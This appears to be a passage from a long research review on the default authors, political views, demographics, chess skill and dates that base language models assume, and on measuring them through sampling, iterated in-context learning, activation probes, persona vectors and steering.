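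- declarations, such as "I want to talk about something."
- rhetorical questions, such as "Shall we explore something?"
- openings of academic prose, such as "This article presents"
- bare punctuation, such as a question mark

For each sample, the software picked one prompt at random and let the model continue it for up to 4,096 tokens, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. It used no chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Sixteen open models from four families each wrote 16,000 samples, or 256,000 in all. GPT-OSS-120B, itself one of the sixteen, then labeled each text with a category and a subcategory. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% of samples it could not label.

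The outputs covered 123 categories with at least 50 samples each, from archaeology to cooking, but the most common topics differed clearly between model families. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common categories were literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen produced a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek's most frequent programming topic was Fortran.

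| Family (models) | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (2) | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek (2) | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen (7) | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama (5) | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

The ratings in the last column come from Claude Opus 4.5. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same texts, the gaps between model families narrowed, though GPT-OSS's texts still tended towards the harder levels. The topic labels are reasonably reliable. Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel about an eighth of the samples, and all three labelers chose the same category for 63% of them. Many disagreements were between related categories such as medicine and biology, and the broad differences between families remained.

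A text counted as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and took up at least 5% of the output. Overall, 6.8% of samples were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Once a loop began, it nearly always ran to the length limit. Loops usually began late, on average about 3,000 characters in for DeepSeek and more than 6,000 for Qwen and GPT-OSS, so most of these texts had a coherent opening. The rates are not strictly comparable with those for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B because the prompts and definitions differ.

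Kwon and Zou checked how far these shares depend on the prompts by splitting the set in half, with three prompts of each style in each half. The two halves gave very similar topics, but the topics differed between styles. Mathematics and programming were the most common after conversational openers, reasoning openers and punctuation, while academic openings led more often to medicine and biology. One would expect this if the models were using the prompt as evidence about the source of the document. Neither "The findings demonstrate" nor "Let's think step by step." names a topic, but the first sounds like the abstract of a medical paper, and people often add the second to mathematics questions for chatbots. The overall shares are averages over 36 posteriors, so a different mix of styles would have given different averages.

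The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about base-model defaults because all sixteen models are post-trained. Kwon and Zou list each as an instruction-following, reasoning or hybrid model. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary from the company where both researchers work, calls the results a glimpse of the "learned generative prior before alignment". That description is misleading because post-training had already changed the networks, even though Kwon and Zou removed the chat template.

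The samples show traces of post-training. Stock courtesies such as "let me know" or "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. One GPT-OSS sample discusses a programming puzzle, including whether it comes from a particular contest, an alternative and a draft plan. It resembles the working that reasoning models write before they answer. Bansal and Sanghavi saw the same thing in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. Given only a start token, it wrote a garbled note about a library book and then "Wait, let me". So GPT-OSS's large share of difficult mathematics and programming may come from its reasoning training, its pretraining corpus or both. Running the same 36 prompts on base models would help to separate the two, at least for Llama and Qwen, whose developers have published base versions of several models.

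The study also labels each sample's topic, not its author. The label "programming" covers a beginner's plea for help, a textbook chapter and a contest solution. One DeepSeek sample labeled "religion" quotes the Gospels and urges the reader to study the Bible, so its speaker is evidently a believer, but an atheist's polemic or an encyclopedia entry on Lent would have received the same label. The difficulty ratings come closer to describing the author because they relate to skill, but a student can copy out a hard problem. A model's preference for a topic also need not reflect its ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples but was not clearly worse than the other models on legal tests.

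### What the chat template changes

When Kwon and Zou put "Let's think step by step." inside a chat template, models often replied with a short question about what the user would like to think through. The template had supplied a speaker, the Assistant, and a listener. It also affects responses to more specific requests. When asked for a metaphor about time inside the template, fourteen models mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

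Asvin G. and Lindsey measured a related difference in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the model's own chat replies, its next-token predictions had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token, which is near certainty. On web text without a chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, about the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. The two conditions differ in both the formatting and the source of the text, and in other tests they found that each matters separately. A post-trained model's narrowest default is therefore the Assistant in a formatted dialogue, and an experiment that keeps the chat template will mostly measure that character.

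### A kind of document instead of an author

The document reading is an objection to asking who the default author is. If a model given an empty prompt often assumes no author at all, the question would make as little sense as asking who wrote a bus timetable.

Much in the samples supports this objection. Llama 3's arithmetic question probably came from a template, and the Vaughn Live guidelines are boilerplate. The GPT-2 researchers identified 604 memorized passages, some from start-token samples and others from samples with extra randomness or a few words of web text as a prompt. News was the largest category, with 109, but log files and error reports came second, with 79. A search for memorized text favors boilerplate, so these counts overstate its share of what GPT-2 writes.

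Base models can also treat an instruction as part of the document they are continuing. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* formatted each prompt as an instruction followed by a space for the response. The base models sometimes finished the response and then wrote another instruction, as if continuing a worksheet, so their text included both the instruction-giver's part and the responder's.

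The clearest case comes from the test by Marks and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a request for a poem about cats by writing notebook settings. A person who types that request into a notebook is probably a programmer trying out a language model, but that person did not write the settings that follow. The settings specify Python 3.12.7, which came out in October 2024, so the imagined file cannot be older than that.

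If every possible author z would continue the prompt with the same text, then the term p(text | prompt, z) in the mixture formula is the same for all of them, and the text carries no evidence about z. A Marxist's notebook settings are identical to a libertarian's, so the sample gives no evidence about the model's default for political views, though the model may still have one. If the file had continued to a cell with the programmer's comments in it, the model would have needed to make some assumption about who was commenting.

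JetMoE's C program is an intermediate case. It opens with a code repository's name, which includes what looks like a person's name, so the first line identifies the author. The next lines load standard libraries, as any C programmer's code would.

The objection is strong for text that software or a committee produces, but weak for text in which a person has to choose what to say. Knowing that a text is a film review narrows down the next sentence, but knowing the reviewer's taste narrows it further, so a network trained to predict text would benefit from tracking both. The objection does rule out treating every sample as evidence of a particular author. An experimenter counting default authors should first set aside samples that anyone could have written.

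### What samples alone can settle

An experimenter can estimate how often a model begins each kind of document by drawing enough samples at temperature 1, without top-p or similar truncation. If the training corpus is public, the experimenter can compare those shares with it. Among texts that have a speaker, the experimenter can also count how many speakers present themselves as doctors, use British spelling, or present themselves as AI systems. These counts give some evidence of the model's defaults even if nobody knows how the network produces them.

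Samples can also show whether a model tracks a writer as well as a genre. One could sort a few thousand restaurant reviews that a base model wrote from the start token by whether the first paragraph uses British or American spelling. If the model tracks only the genre, the spelling should not predict whether the second paragraph gives prices in pounds or dollars. If the spelling predicts the currency about as strongly as it does in human reviews, the model's text carries information about the writer from one paragraph to the next. The test uses two different traits because a network could keep up British spelling merely by copying the pattern of earlier words.

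Even a perfect record of a network's outputs leaves open what the network represents, because the same distribution over texts can be a mixture in more than one way. In the earlier example, replacing the reporters, customers and diarists with three genres (news, reviews and diaries) gives exactly the same probabilities. A network that represents people could therefore write the same text as one that represents only genres. If a document is very common, the network could also have memorized it.

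A more specific prompt does not remove this ambiguity. "My job is to" forces the model to write as someone with a job, so every completion will seem to have an author. But the prompt also rules out the notebooks, licenses and arithmetic questions that the model might have written without it.

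## The views, background, skill and date models assume

An opinion poll question doesn't name its respondent, so a base model that continues it must infer who is answering. The same is true of "Tell me about yourself" or the first moves of a chess game. But such prompts can still contain clues about the author, as when a poll about life in America implies that the respondent lives there.

### Political and social views

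The best-known measurement is in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of US adults. Four of the models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs (though j1-grande may have had some instruction training). To find a model's default, they gave it only the question and the lettered options. They recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, excluded the refusal option, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

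They then compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N options, the match is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, times the number of steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If a whole group answers "A great deal" and the model puts everything on "Not at all", three steps away, the match is 0. Identical distributions score 1. The table gives averages over all questions.

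| Group | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.797 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.797 |

All four base models gave answers closest to those of moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models resemble each other because they were trained on text from similar groups of internet writers.

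But the groups' scores differ by only 0.02 or 0.03, and a model could get such scores without any political views. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options. A model that ignores the question and gives each option 25% scores 0.83 against that group. Against a more united group that splits 60, 25, 10 and 5%, it scores 0.70. Such a model will therefore score highest against the group whose answers are most evenly spread, which could plausibly be moderates.

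The results for ada fit this suspicion. It was the smallest of OpenAI's base models, yet it matches every group in the table better than the other three do. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models which group the respondent belonged to, most models moved somewhat closer to that group, but ada was the exception. If ada had inferred a moderate respondent from the question alone, its answers should have changed when the prompt described someone else.

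Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they shuffled the options or reworded the prompt. This makes a fixed preference for the letter A an unlikely explanation, but shuffling would not change a flat distribution. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) found in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* that base models often give the valid answer letters little total probability. Reading only the letters and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one then produces a full distribution of opinions, even though the most likely continuation may be something other than one of these letters.

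Newer poll studies with base models tend to give the model a respondent before asking the questions. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses life stories that base models wrote earlier. Llama-3.1-8B read each story and then answered a Pew poll on politics as its narrator, 34,905 times in all. After Yu and colleagues matched the narrators to real respondents by demographics, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.22 to 0.25, depending on the matching method. The distance was 0.35 to 0.39 when a plain list of demographic facts replaced the story, and 0.09 between two random halves of the human sample. A model can therefore answer fairly well as an author described in the prompt, but the study doesn't test which author it assumes when the prompt describes none.

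### Background

The life stories themselves are better evidence about defaults. Moon and colleagues gave the base model davinci-002 a question with the answer left blank. The question began, "Tell me about yourself. How old are you? Where did you grow up?" and went on to cover the events that had shaped the speaker and what mattered to them. They sampled about 10,000 stories at temperature 1.

Few of the stories state everything a census would record, so Moon and colleagues used language models to estimate the narrators' demographics. GPT-4o first looked for explicit statements of age, income and education. For everything else, Llama 3 was given the story and a demographic question, and it answered the question 40 times. The answers give each narrator a spread of possible incomes or ethnicities.

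*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single prompt with a ten-question interview and included all the model's earlier answers with each new question. Three base models (Mistral-Small, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) generated about 40,000 interviews averaging 2,500 tokens. A post-trained model filtered out answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray code.

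| Share of narrators | US census, 2021 | Moon and colleagues | Kang and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 17.8% | 42.5% | 31.9% |
| Aged 65 or over | 22.7% | 7.7% | 17.8% |
| Female | 51.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 35.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Income $100,000 or more | 35.8% | 24.4% | 43.0% |
| White | 63.7% | 40.8% | 46.6% |

In both collections, the narrators are younger and better educated than American adults. This isn't evidence that the model is distorted, because an ideal model's prior would weight groups by how many documents they write, not by their numbers in the census, and young graduates probably write more than their share of the personal text on the web. It would be better to compare the narrators with the people who describe themselves in the training corpus, but neither study estimates the makeup of that group.

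The two collections also differ from each other. Women are 29% of the narrators in one and half in the other, where high earners are also much more common. The models, prompts and filtering all changed between the studies, so any of them could have caused these differences.

The wording of the prompt affects which narrator a model assumes. Moon and colleagues kept their prompt simple because complex or academic language produced more highly educated narrators. One of the interview questions, "How have you been thinking about race in the U.S. recently?", strongly implies that the narrator lives in the United States. The prompt for davinci-002 does not specify a country, although the survey then sorts everyone into American categories.

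The survey may also introduce its own bias. If a story never touches on race, Llama 3's answer is a guess based on the model's associations with such narrators. Calibrated guesses would still give the right shares over many stories, but Llama 3 did not write the stories, so its guesses could be systematically wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that the labels for their pool of 34,907 narrators, which also rely on a model's guesses, may contain errors and stereotypes.

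Despite these problems, the stories do not converge on one person. In the interviews, the most common ten-word phrase about the narrator's origins is "I was born and raised in a small town in". It occurs 285 times, which is less than 1% of the stories if the count covers all 40,000. By contrast, *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of personas invented by post-trained models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports average ages of 28 to 32, mostly in major US cities, and no Muslims or Jews. The study asked for personas outright, so its prompts are not comparable, but the base models' range of ages is clearly wider.

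### Skill at chess

Skill is easier to study in chess because it shows in the moves, which an experimenter can score. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of real games, without giving it the rules. The model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict moves. For example, a player who has just blundered is more likely to blunder again. When Karvonen shifted the model's activations towards high skill, its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. So in at least some games, the model had been playing below its ability, as it must to predict weaker players well.

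Beginners and grandmasters both open by advancing the king's pawn two squares, so that move gives a model trained on chess games no sign of the player's skill. To predict the next move, an ideal predictor must rely mostly on the spread of skill in its training games, weighted towards frequent players. If the software samples each move, one game may look like a beginner's and the next like an expert's.

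Greedy decoding would make the same model look stronger. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in a certain position, while the others scatter over several different mistakes. The right move is then the most likely one, so greedy decoding always plays it. Over ten such positions, the average player makes four mistakes and the greedy model makes none, so a win rate measured this way overstates the skill the model assumes. A better measure would be the probability the model gives to typical beginners' mistakes just after the opening. Karvonen's 2.6-fold gain shows that the model's play depends on its estimate of skill, but not what that estimate is at the first move.

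An experimenter can also reveal the player's skill by accident. Many game records start with the players' ratings, so a prompt in that format includes the skill level. Even without ratings, the opponent's moves are evidence of the player's skill, because chess sites usually pair players of similar strength. If the opponent is a strong chess program, a good predictor should infer that the player whose moves it is predicting is probably strong too.

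### Date of writing

The date a base model assumes by default should be earlier than its training cutoff, because the corpus also contains older text. If the corpus had equal amounts of text from each of the ten years before the cutoff, the average document would be five years old at the cutoff. The growth of the web would move the default date closer to the cutoff, and large collections of old books would move it earlier.

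Clues in the text often give only the earliest possible date, as the Python version in Claude Opus 4.6's notebook settings did. An age combined with a dated event is more informative. One narrator in the collection by Moon and colleagues is 30 and has been out of school since 2011. If he left between the ages of 18 and 20, he is speaking between 2021 and 2023. One narrator is weak evidence, but an experimenter could collect every story that gives both an age and a dated event, then plot the implied years. This would avoid asking the model for the date directly, since the question might make it write as someone looking at a calendar.

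Researchers who simulate people have had more reason to set the date than to find out which date the model assumes by default. In the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) simulated supporters of the two US parties playing games about sharing money with and trusting each other. Kang varied the year, the framing of the game and the population from which the players came. Such an experiment measures how a stated year changes behavior, so it doesn't show which year the model would have assumed.

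### Human or AI

Until a few years ago, almost every first-person speaker in a corpus was a human or a fictional character. Corpora now include chatbot transcripts, so a base model has to assign some probability to the speaker being an AI system. That probability should depend heavily on the prompt's layout. Suppose AI systems wrote 1% of the first-person text in a corpus and people wrote the rest, and a certain question-and-answer layout is 100 times as common in the AI text as in the human text. After a prompt in that layout, the speaker is about as likely to be an AI system as a person.

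There is little evidence from base models. In the interview study, Kang and colleagues had the checking model reject answers from non-human speakers, and their instructions to it include the example "As an AI model, I was born in 2021." The example shows that they wanted to exclude such speakers, but not how often the base models produced them or whether any base model wrote that sentence. The finished interviews can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the filter removes AI speakers.

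The interview would be a poor test even without the filter, because its first question is about the speaker's childhood, education and family, which strongly suggests a human. An instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" suggests an assistant instead, and it brought out assistant-like language in the small test of Llama 3 8B. A fairer test would put a neutral question such as "Who is writing this?" into several layouts, including a letter, a forum thread and a script with two unnamed speakers. Comparing models whose corpora end before and after late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would then show how much the transcripts affect the answers.

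### Iterated in-context learning

All these methods ask a question once and take the answer as the default. Iterated in-context learning, the method that Zhu and Griffiths adapted from psychology, makes each answer the source of the next question. For the bias of a coin, it works like this:

1. The experimenter picks a starting result, such as three heads in ten flips.
2. The model sees this result and predicts the number of heads in 100 more flips.
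3. A computer turns the prediction into a probability of heads and simulates ten new flips.
4. The new result replaces the old one in the question, and the procedure repeats.

Call the model's guess h and the data d. If the model is Bayesian, each guess is a sample from p(h | d). Suppose that the guesses at some round already follow the prior p(h). The next guess h′ then has the distribution

Σ_d p(h′ | d) Σ_h p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

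The inner sum gives the overall frequency of each result d. The last step uses the calibration identity again, which says that posteriors average out to the prior. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Under fairly mild conditions, it also reaches the prior from any starting point, because each round weakens the influence of the first result.

Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's chains for men's lifespans settled in about two rounds, while those for film earnings took 11. They also applied the method to events that GPT-4 tended not to predict when asked directly. For the arrival of superhuman AI, the chains settled on a median of 2042. That experiment did not allow simulated dates before 2024, so the set-up supplied the present year.

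The argument fails if the model doesn't sample from a posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) considers a model that just repeats the proportion it has seen. After seeing seven heads in ten flips, it estimates 70 in 100. The next ten flips, simulated at that rate, might include eight heads, which would change the estimate to 80 in 100. The estimate keeps changing at random until all ten flips come up heads or all ten come up tails, and then it stays fixed.

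Let θ be the current proportion of heads. The quantity θ(1 − θ) is largest for a fair coin and zero for a completely biased one. Its expected value falls by a tenth each round, so it is 72% lower after 12 rounds. The chains collect near θ = 0 and θ = 1, producing the U shape that Zhu and Griffiths reported as GPT-4's prior, although the model behind these chains includes no prior beliefs about coins.

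Cui and Yu propose a test that varies the chain's starting result. In a chain of Bayesian guesses, the start doesn't affect the final distribution. In the copying chain, the average proportion never changes, so a chain that starts at three heads in ten ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. They tried this on six models, all post-trained. With coins, GPT-4o mini behaved like the copying chain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave a bell-shaped distribution around one half from every start. GPT-4o always ended near all heads, apparently because it avoids predicting zero heads, which leaves only one end where a chain can get stuck. GPT-4o passed the test because it ended in the same place from every start, but its result is no more a belief about coins than GPT-4o mini's.

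All six models settled on similar life expectancy distributions regardless of the starting age, which Cui and Yu take as a sign that the models were sampling. But a model that answered "78" for every man under 70 would also produce the same distribution from any of those starting ages. That distribution would be a narrow peak, while a realistic prior includes many men who die at 50. Changing the starting age can therefore reveal a false prior, but passing this test doesn't confirm that the prior is true. Confirming it would also require asking the same question repeatedly and checking that the answers vary as much as a posterior should.

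The prompts in these experiments also specify an author. Following Zhu and Griffiths, Cui and Yu used a coin prompt in which they told the model to imagine being a participant in a psychology experiment. The lifespan prompt addresses the model as an expert at predicting future events. At best, the chain therefore finds the prior of the character described in the prompt.

A version for base models could avoid this by having the model guess the author. The model would write a text, guess who wrote it, write a new text as that person, and so on. The backstory studies carry out roughly the first two steps, but one model writes and another guesses, and the convergence argument requires the same model to do both. Base models would also suit this method better than the models Cui and Yu tested, because base models usually spread their probability more widely.

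### One person or several

The results above don't describe one consistent person. In the poll study, the base models came closest to the views of people with low incomes, but the narrators in the interviews have high incomes more often than American adults do. The studies used different models and different kinds of document, and people who fill in questionnaires probably differ from people who tell their life stories. The results for age agree better. Older people are scarce in both collections of stories, and all nine models in the poll study matched the views of people over 65 poorly.

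Santurkar and colleagues tested whether a model's views fit the same group on every topic. For each model, they found the group whose opinions it matched best overall, then counted the topics on which that group was also the best match. Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, the base models scored between 0.56 and 0.62, where 1 means the same group every time. Santurkar and colleagues call this "a patchwork of disparate opinions".

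The patchwork of views may come from asking the models each question separately, which left nothing to connect their answers on guns with their answers on religion. A mixture of people with consistent views could produce the same scores if different people had more weight on different topics. An experimenter has to ask the same simulated author several questions in a row to find out whether that author's views are coherent.

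Moon and colleagues did this with their narrators using Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers to related questions correlate more strongly. Narrators played by Llama 3 70B, with one of the two matching methods, were about as consistent as real respondents on a Pew poll about politics (0.65 against 0.64) and somewhat less consistent on Pew polls about food and medicine (0.71 against 0.78) and AI (0.74 against 0.83). By contrast, simulated people's traits correlated too strongly on the personality questionnaires described earlier. The survey format can also inflate alpha. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored as high as 0.78 on the food and medicine poll, which Moon and colleagues attribute to its tendency to repeat its previous answer.

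These narrators each had a long story, to which Moon and colleagues had added demographic facts, but a narrator's identity can still change partway through the story itself. One of the sample interviews in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* features a songwriter who was born in India to a doctor and a nurse and moved to the United States as a child. Six answers later, he refers to "white men like myself". Both statements could be true, but it seems more likely that the model failed to keep his background consistent and defaulted to a more common kind of American narrator.

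The songwriter is supposed to be one person, so a model that kept track of him should have given him one background. If the contradiction were between two runs, it could simply mean two different people, as Kang and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper.

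## Reading the assumed author from a model's activations

A base model writes each text as only one of the authors it might have assumed, so an experimenter needs many samples to see the whole range. The network's activations might reveal that range at once. As a transformer reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the network predicts the next token from the numbers at the last token. If these numbers include an estimate of who is writing, a researcher could in principle read it before the model writes anything. This might also show whether the network represents writers or only genres, which researchers cannot determine from samples alone.

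### How the method works

Take religious belief as the trait. A researcher who wanted to know how often a base model assumes a religious author would go through six steps:

1. Collect blog posts on the same everyday subjects, such as recipes and car repairs, by believers and non-believers. The labels should come from somewhere other than the posts, such as the writers' profiles.
2. Run the base model over the posts, record its activations at one layer, and find what distinguishes the two groups.
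3. Check the result on posts by people who contributed nothing to step 2. Otherwise the method may only have learned to recognize particular writers.
4. Give the model prompts that specify no author, and take the same reading at the last token of each.
5. Let the model continue those prompts many times, and count the believers among the writers.
6. Change the activations in the direction found in step 2, and see whether the share of believers changes too.

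There are two common tools for step 2. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A persona vector needs no training, only subtraction. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain, Chen and colleagues developed it for post-trained models. The formula is a difference of means:

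v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average of the activations over the believers' posts and h̄⁻ the average over the other posts. The result v is a direction in activation space. To see how far a new state h lies in that direction, one projects it:

s = h · v / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The raw value of s means little, so it helps to rescale it until the average non-believer's post scores 0 and the average believer's post scores 1:

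r = (h − h̄⁻) · v / ‖v‖²

If a default is only a learned estimate of who writes, r should have a definite value after a prompt that gives no evidence. Suppose that believers wrote 25% of the corpus, and that the network's state moves along v in proportion to the probability it gives to a believer, much as the small transformers of Shai and colleagues represented their belief states. Recipes reveal little about faith, so that probability might average 40% over believers' posts and 20% over the others. Before any evidence it is 25%, so

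r = (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.25

This equals the believers' share of the corpus. By the calibration identity, the posteriors average to the prior, so r equals that share however much or little the posts reveal. The argument assumes that the posts are a representative sample of the corpus and that nothing else about a neutral prompt, such as its length or genre, moves the state along v. It doesn't carry over directly to a probe. A probe trained on equal numbers of believers and non-believers has a built-in prior of 50%, which the researcher would have to correct.

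Step 6 is steering. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, software changes the state at one layer while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

The factor μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.1 pushes the state by a tenth of that length. If the model then writes as a believer more often, the direction affects its output. A probe's accuracy alone can't show this, because a network may contain information it never uses.

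### What the wording already gives away

A probe can also succeed just by picking up on word choice. If believers write "blessed" more often, a classifier that only counts words will also tell the groups apart, and the probe may have found only a trace of that word.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that one can reach from simple inputs such as word counts, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. What matters is how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

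(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that had to pool the results of several simulated studies. When the data changed, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop does not show that the network failed, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the gap. Garg then re-examined four influential studies of language models, including one on the demographics of users. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the text, while the text itself largely explained others.

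The most relevant test with base models concerns whether a writer is a human or an AI. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions 641 German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and asked in the prompt, after each text, whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock fitted probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any answer, and compared the probes with word counts and with the models' own answers. The table converts the scores into the chance that a random AI text looks more AI-like than a random human one, so 50% is guessing. The rows for probes and answers give medians.

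| Source of the judgment | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| Word frequencies | 89% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Base models' answers | 44% | 51% | 56% |

The activations clearly contain information about the author, but word counts identify the author at least as well. The probe's success is therefore no evidence for anything beyond the words. The network may still have a notion of an AI author, since it too has to infer authors from words.

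When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, it tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, scoring about 37% in the Gemma 3 models. Features that mark AI text in a newspaper apparently mark human text in a chat. A prompt such as "Actually," is even less like a newspaper article than a chat message, so a probe trained on news could misread the model's default author in either direction.

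The last row of the table is a reason not to rely on asking the model who wrote a text. Laubrock's models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and much larger ones do better. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can identify a text's human or AI author from a single sample. But two of the models in that study, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% and 99% of the texts, respectively. Laubrock's study also did not test how models continue a text. A base model might use its information about the author to continue a text in the right style, even if it doesn't use it to answer a question.

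In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), probes for the warmth and competence that a message conveys were more accurate than a word-count baseline, but language models had written those messages under instructions to convey particular traits. People's traits are harder to detect in ordinary conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes probes for traits such as users' age, gender and education in Gemma and Llama models. On a measure that gives each group the same weight, the best scores were around 40 out of 100 with groups of natural size and around 70 with groups of equal size. Writers who don't set out to display their age or schooling evidently leave only weak traces of them in the activations.

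Probes are even harder to validate on neutral prompts. A document's first word, "The", gives almost no evidence of whether its author is a believer, so even the best possible probe would do barely better than guessing. A researcher therefore can't confirm a probe's accuracy on the prompts that matter for the default, but can still check the average by comparing r with the share of believers among authors in the corpus and in the model's continuations.

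### The first token

A model's activations at the start token are highly abnormal, which complicates the most obvious way to read its default author, from that token with nothing after it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few activations at certain tokens, usually including the first, grow far larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the output of the second layer. From the third layer on, attention, which lets a token use information from earlier ones, goes mostly to the two tokens with these large activations.

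Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token acts as a sink whether or not it is a special start token, and it works like a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the content. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in an early block of Llama-3.2-1B, the first token receives on average 89% of all attention.

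These activations are so large that they can make a projection misleading. Suppose ordinary states have a length of 100 and the first token's state has a length of 5,000. Even if the first token's state is almost at right angles to v, with a cosine of only 0.02, its projection is 5,000 × 0.02 = 100, the same as that of an ordinary state pointing entirely along v. The researcher would conclude from this chance overlap that the model assumes an extremely devout author by default.

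A probe can't read the assumed author from the start token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the state of a fixed first token doesn't depend on the text that follows. A believer's post and a non-believer's post therefore have the same activations at that token. Dropping the special token and starting with a real word barely helps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that from a certain layer on, the first token's state points in almost the same direction whatever the input.

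The activations at the first token must still carry some information about typical documents, since the network has to predict the second token from them. But a vector derived from ordinary text is unsuitable for finding that information. In Llama-3.2-1B, lowering a single value at the input of an early block eliminated the massive activations and cut the first token's share of attention to about 46%. A researcher could remove the massive activations this way before taking a reading, though the reading would then come from an altered network.

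It is safer to read the activations a few tokens into the text, after an opening such as "I wanted to say that", than at the very start. Some later tokens can still become attention sinks, including commas, periods, line breaks and words that carry little meaning, such as "the". The bare punctuation marks among Kwon and Zou's neutral prompts would be especially risky. Any real opening also gives a little evidence about its author, so one would need to average over many different openings.

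### Uncertain or moderate

Suppose a researcher has avoided these problems and measures the assumed author's political views on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 1 (right-wing). If neutral prompts score 0.5, the model may be assuming a moderate, or it may be giving equal probability to a committed socialist and a committed conservative. Both would produce the same score if the activations represent a weighted average over possible authors. A prompt that the model treats as the start of a software license would also score 0.5, because the writer's politics make no difference there.

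Sampling several continuations from the model and taking the reading again after a page of text can separate the first two cases. If the model assumes a moderate, the readings should still be near 0.5. If it was undecided between the extremes, each sample will have settled on one of them, and the readings will cluster near 0 and 1. Because the average should stay near 0.5 in both cases, the readings have to be compared by their spread.

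We can also look for a second direction without writing anything, by subtracting the average activation for the two extremes from the average for real moderates. If the network represents moderates as a distinct type, a moderate default lies further along this direction than an undecided one. The direction will contain nothing useful if the network represents politics only as a position on a single line.

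Lu and colleagues located the Assistant of three post-trained models along ten axes on which fictional roles differ. The Assistant lay close to one end of the main axis. On the other nine, it lay 27% to 50% of the way from the nearer end to the other. These published averages don't show whether the Assistant is moderate in those respects or gives varied answers that average out to the middle.

### Reading before the model writes

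Both of the main studies of persona directions average activations over the tokens the model generates. This is sensible for finding a direction, since a long answer contains much more evidence about a character than a prompt does. It would be a mistake for reading the default author, because by the end of a paragraph the model is writing as one of the possible authors. If a quarter of the model's authors are believers, the reading from a single sample will usually be near the average non-believer, and sometimes near the average believer.

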